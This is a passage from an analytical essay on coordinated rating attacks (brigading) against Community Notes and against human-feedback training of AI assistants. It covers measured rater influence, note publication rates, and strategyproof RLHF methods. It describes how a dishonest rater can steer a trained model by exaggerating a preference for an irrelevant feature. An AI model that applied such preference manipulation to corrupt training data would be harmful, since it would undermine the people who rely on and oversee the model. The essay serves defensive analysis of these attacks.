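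To save computing time, X now generally stops rescoring notes after 14 days. This also protects older notes from late attacks, but it preserves mistakes too.

Influence is also very uneven among raters. Nudo and colleagues reran the algorithm on the real ratings from 2021 to 2025 without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that had been public, 4,587 (about 3%) no longer qualified to be shown. The most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the rest.

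The ten weren't necessarily cheating, since dropping very active people removes a lot of data whatever their motives. The simulation also reopened old notes that X would have left alone. Still, an operator should worry if ten volunteers can affect thousands of outcomes. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one person's activity counts, but they didn't test this. A limit would do little against a brigade, since each member might rate only once.

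### Notes that never appear

Community Notes is cautious partly because it publishes very little. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street, allows a comparison with earlier periods.

| Source | Period | Share of notes that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2024 | 10.0% |
| Truong and colleagues, citing earlier work | January 2021 to January 2025 | 8.3% |
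| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 8.9% of human notes, 18.0% of AI notes |

Truong and colleagues also cite a figure of about 6% for Meta's version. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because many notes are wrong or unnecessary, but most notes receive no verdict.

One reason is a shortage of raters. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become public, and Miller and colleagues found in June 2026 that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The shortage seems to be getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore appears to have barely changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

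Disagreement is the other reason. Among human-written notes that had ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, leaving about 81% undecided. R Street explains that the system deliberately holds back notes with one-sided support, even when most of their raters approve. An assistant that needed this kind of agreement for every answer would often have no approved answer to give.

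X let AI programs write notes so that more of them would appear in time to be useful. The largest of these programs is a shared AI system built by Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. It wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026. One of its writing models is a version of the Grok language model that they trained further on Community Notes data, so the community's past ratings shape what the model writes. To save raters' time, the program deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three.

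That is efficient, but it may give the first few raters a lot of power. Three hostile people who arrive early might get a good note deleted before anyone else has considered it. The program looks at which side the ratings come from, which should help. Miller and colleagues measured how many useful notes it produced and how few ratings it used, but not how well it withstood an organized attack.

### Making dishonest ratings unprofitable

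Another line of research tries to remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), deals directly with training AI assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

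Two existing methods are provably not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. For one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about but that steers the model. For example, if answers with bullet points also tended to favour cyclists, a cyclist might pretend to strongly prefer bullet points.

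Complete protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce average satisfaction. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or 2.5% with 40 raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Average satisfaction can therefore be very low when everyone else disagrees with that voter or when both options are bad.

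Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from each person's comparisons how much that person values each feature of an answer.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across people, allowing for every value within the margins.
4. Choose the way of answering that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

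Most of the protection comes from using the median instead of the average. Suppose five people want the assistant's caution set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average and the median are both 5. If the person who wants 8 claims to want 100, the average rises to 23.4 but the median stays at 5.

Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the most a person can gain by lying is κ√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible ways of answering poorly. The method's shortfall from the best possible result is at most about

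√(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*),

where κ\* is a similar measure that considers only the best way of answering. More people make the first part smaller but the second part larger. To keep the second part steady when the number of people doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

These mathematical guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the assistant must be able to produce any combination of those features on average. Real answers are rarely so flexible. For example, an answer that covers every danger can't also be very short.

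The method also guards against the wrong threat for this purpose, because it limits what one person can gain by lying while everyone else's ratings stay the same. If 500 cyclists join 200 drivers, the median rater is very likely a cyclist, who may sincerely dislike the motorway answer. The method aims for the average satisfaction of all the raters and treats them as representative of the population, so it assumes that everyone's ratings should be pooled. It would be more useful as a defence against a few drivers who exaggerate, after the operator had decided who had standing.

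### Investigating a surge

When 500 ratings arrive from one subreddit in an evening, the operator can hold them instead of deleting them. Holding ratings does less damage than holding comments, because nobody is waiting to read a rating. The assistant would keep its existing answer for a few days while someone checked whether the raters had followed a call to vote.

Early moderation matters more for ratings used to train an AI system than for comments in a thread. A moderator can delete a comment a week later, but once a company has trained a model on a set of ratings, it can't simply take them out. It may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training. It would help to store ratings in dated batches and keep unusual ones out of the next update until someone has looked at them.

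The operator could also compare the ratings from before and after the link appeared. When judging raters, the original Community Notes filter similarly counted only the ratings they made before a note had a verdict they could copy. In the motorway example, approval would be 90% before the link and 10% among the new arrivals, which is a good reason to investigate. But a rule that always favoured early ratings would reward whichever group rated first.

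Truong and colleagues suggest that a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that become public could also reveal an attack. In their simulations, that share fell from about 20% to 1% for targeted notes but didn't change for other notes. They haven't tested this as a way to detect attacks, and they warn that the algorithm is often wrong about which side a note is on.

Honest surges of ratings will look much like brigading. If a manufacturer recalls a popular car because its brakes fail, thousands of drivers may suddenly mark down an answer that calls it safe. Holding those ratings for a week could get someone killed. For safety questions, the operator should review the answer before investigating the raters.

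### Hearing appeals

A community can appeal a decision only if it knows about it. Wikipedia's banned editors know about their bans, but the cyclists might never learn that the operator had discounted their ratings, or the drivers that it had counted them. The operator would have to tell both communities' moderators what it had done and roughly why.

Community Notes has a kind of automatic appeals process, because an undecided note can still become public if people from the other side come to support it. This requires no judge, but it helps only if those people turn up. It also can't address a complaint that the raters had no standing to rate. Someone has to hear that complaint, preferably someone other than the employee who made the decision.

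As with other sanctions, a temporary hold needs less proof than a permanent loss of standing. Appeals can be difficult to handle because the best evidence may be other people's private conversations with the assistant, which the operator shouldn't hand over. A hostile community could also try to wear the staff down by appealing every decision, so the operator might hear a second appeal only when there is new evidence.

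### The power to overrule minorities

All these protections require an operator to decide who counts as a driver, which ratings look suspicious and whose appeal succeeds. Critics of central power can fairly object that the operator could use the same tools against any minority it found inconvenient. Suppose disabled drivers organize on their own forum to mark down answers that ignore adapted cars. They would arrive together through one link and give similar ratings, so they would look like a brigade by every test described above.

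Rules can produce this result even when nobody means harm. A filter that drops people who match the consensus less than 66% of the time will drop some cheats, but also anyone who honestly disagrees with the majority on four notes in ten.

Even the search for agreement protects only some minorities. The algorithm places everyone on one scale, so it detects a minority only if its members are grouped together at one end. Suppose 5% of the drivers and 5% of the cyclists also ride motorcycles, and all the motorcyclists reject an answer that everyone else likes. The answer has 95% approval in both groups, so by the earlier calculation it scores 0.95 − 0.17 = 0.78, almost twice the score it needs. Truong and colleagues make the related point that a single number can't capture differences of race, gender, age and income.

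Defenders of a central layer can reply that minorities also do badly without one. Under pooling, 500 cyclists overrule 200 drivers on a question about motorways, even if no official abuses their power. The drivers are protected only if some body can rule that the question is theirs to decide.

They can also point to openness. X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes so that anyone can audit them, and Nudo et al. and Chuai et al. could find the system's weaknesses only because of this. Such audits do provide a check on X, but a limited one, because X doesn't have to act on what outsiders find. An assistant's operator would find it harder to be this open because its ratings come from private conversations.

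The objection is stronger against some powers than others. A short hold on ratings is easy to reverse and leaves the existing answer in place. The power to decide standing is much more dangerous, because people who lose standing also lose their means of objecting through ratings. An operator could reduce that danger by publishing its rules on standing before any dispute arises and by letting outsiders hear appeals. It could also let people without standing flag factual errors, which a reviewer would check regardless of how many people had complained. The disabled drivers would then need only one good argument about adapted cars, even if they had all arrived through the same link.
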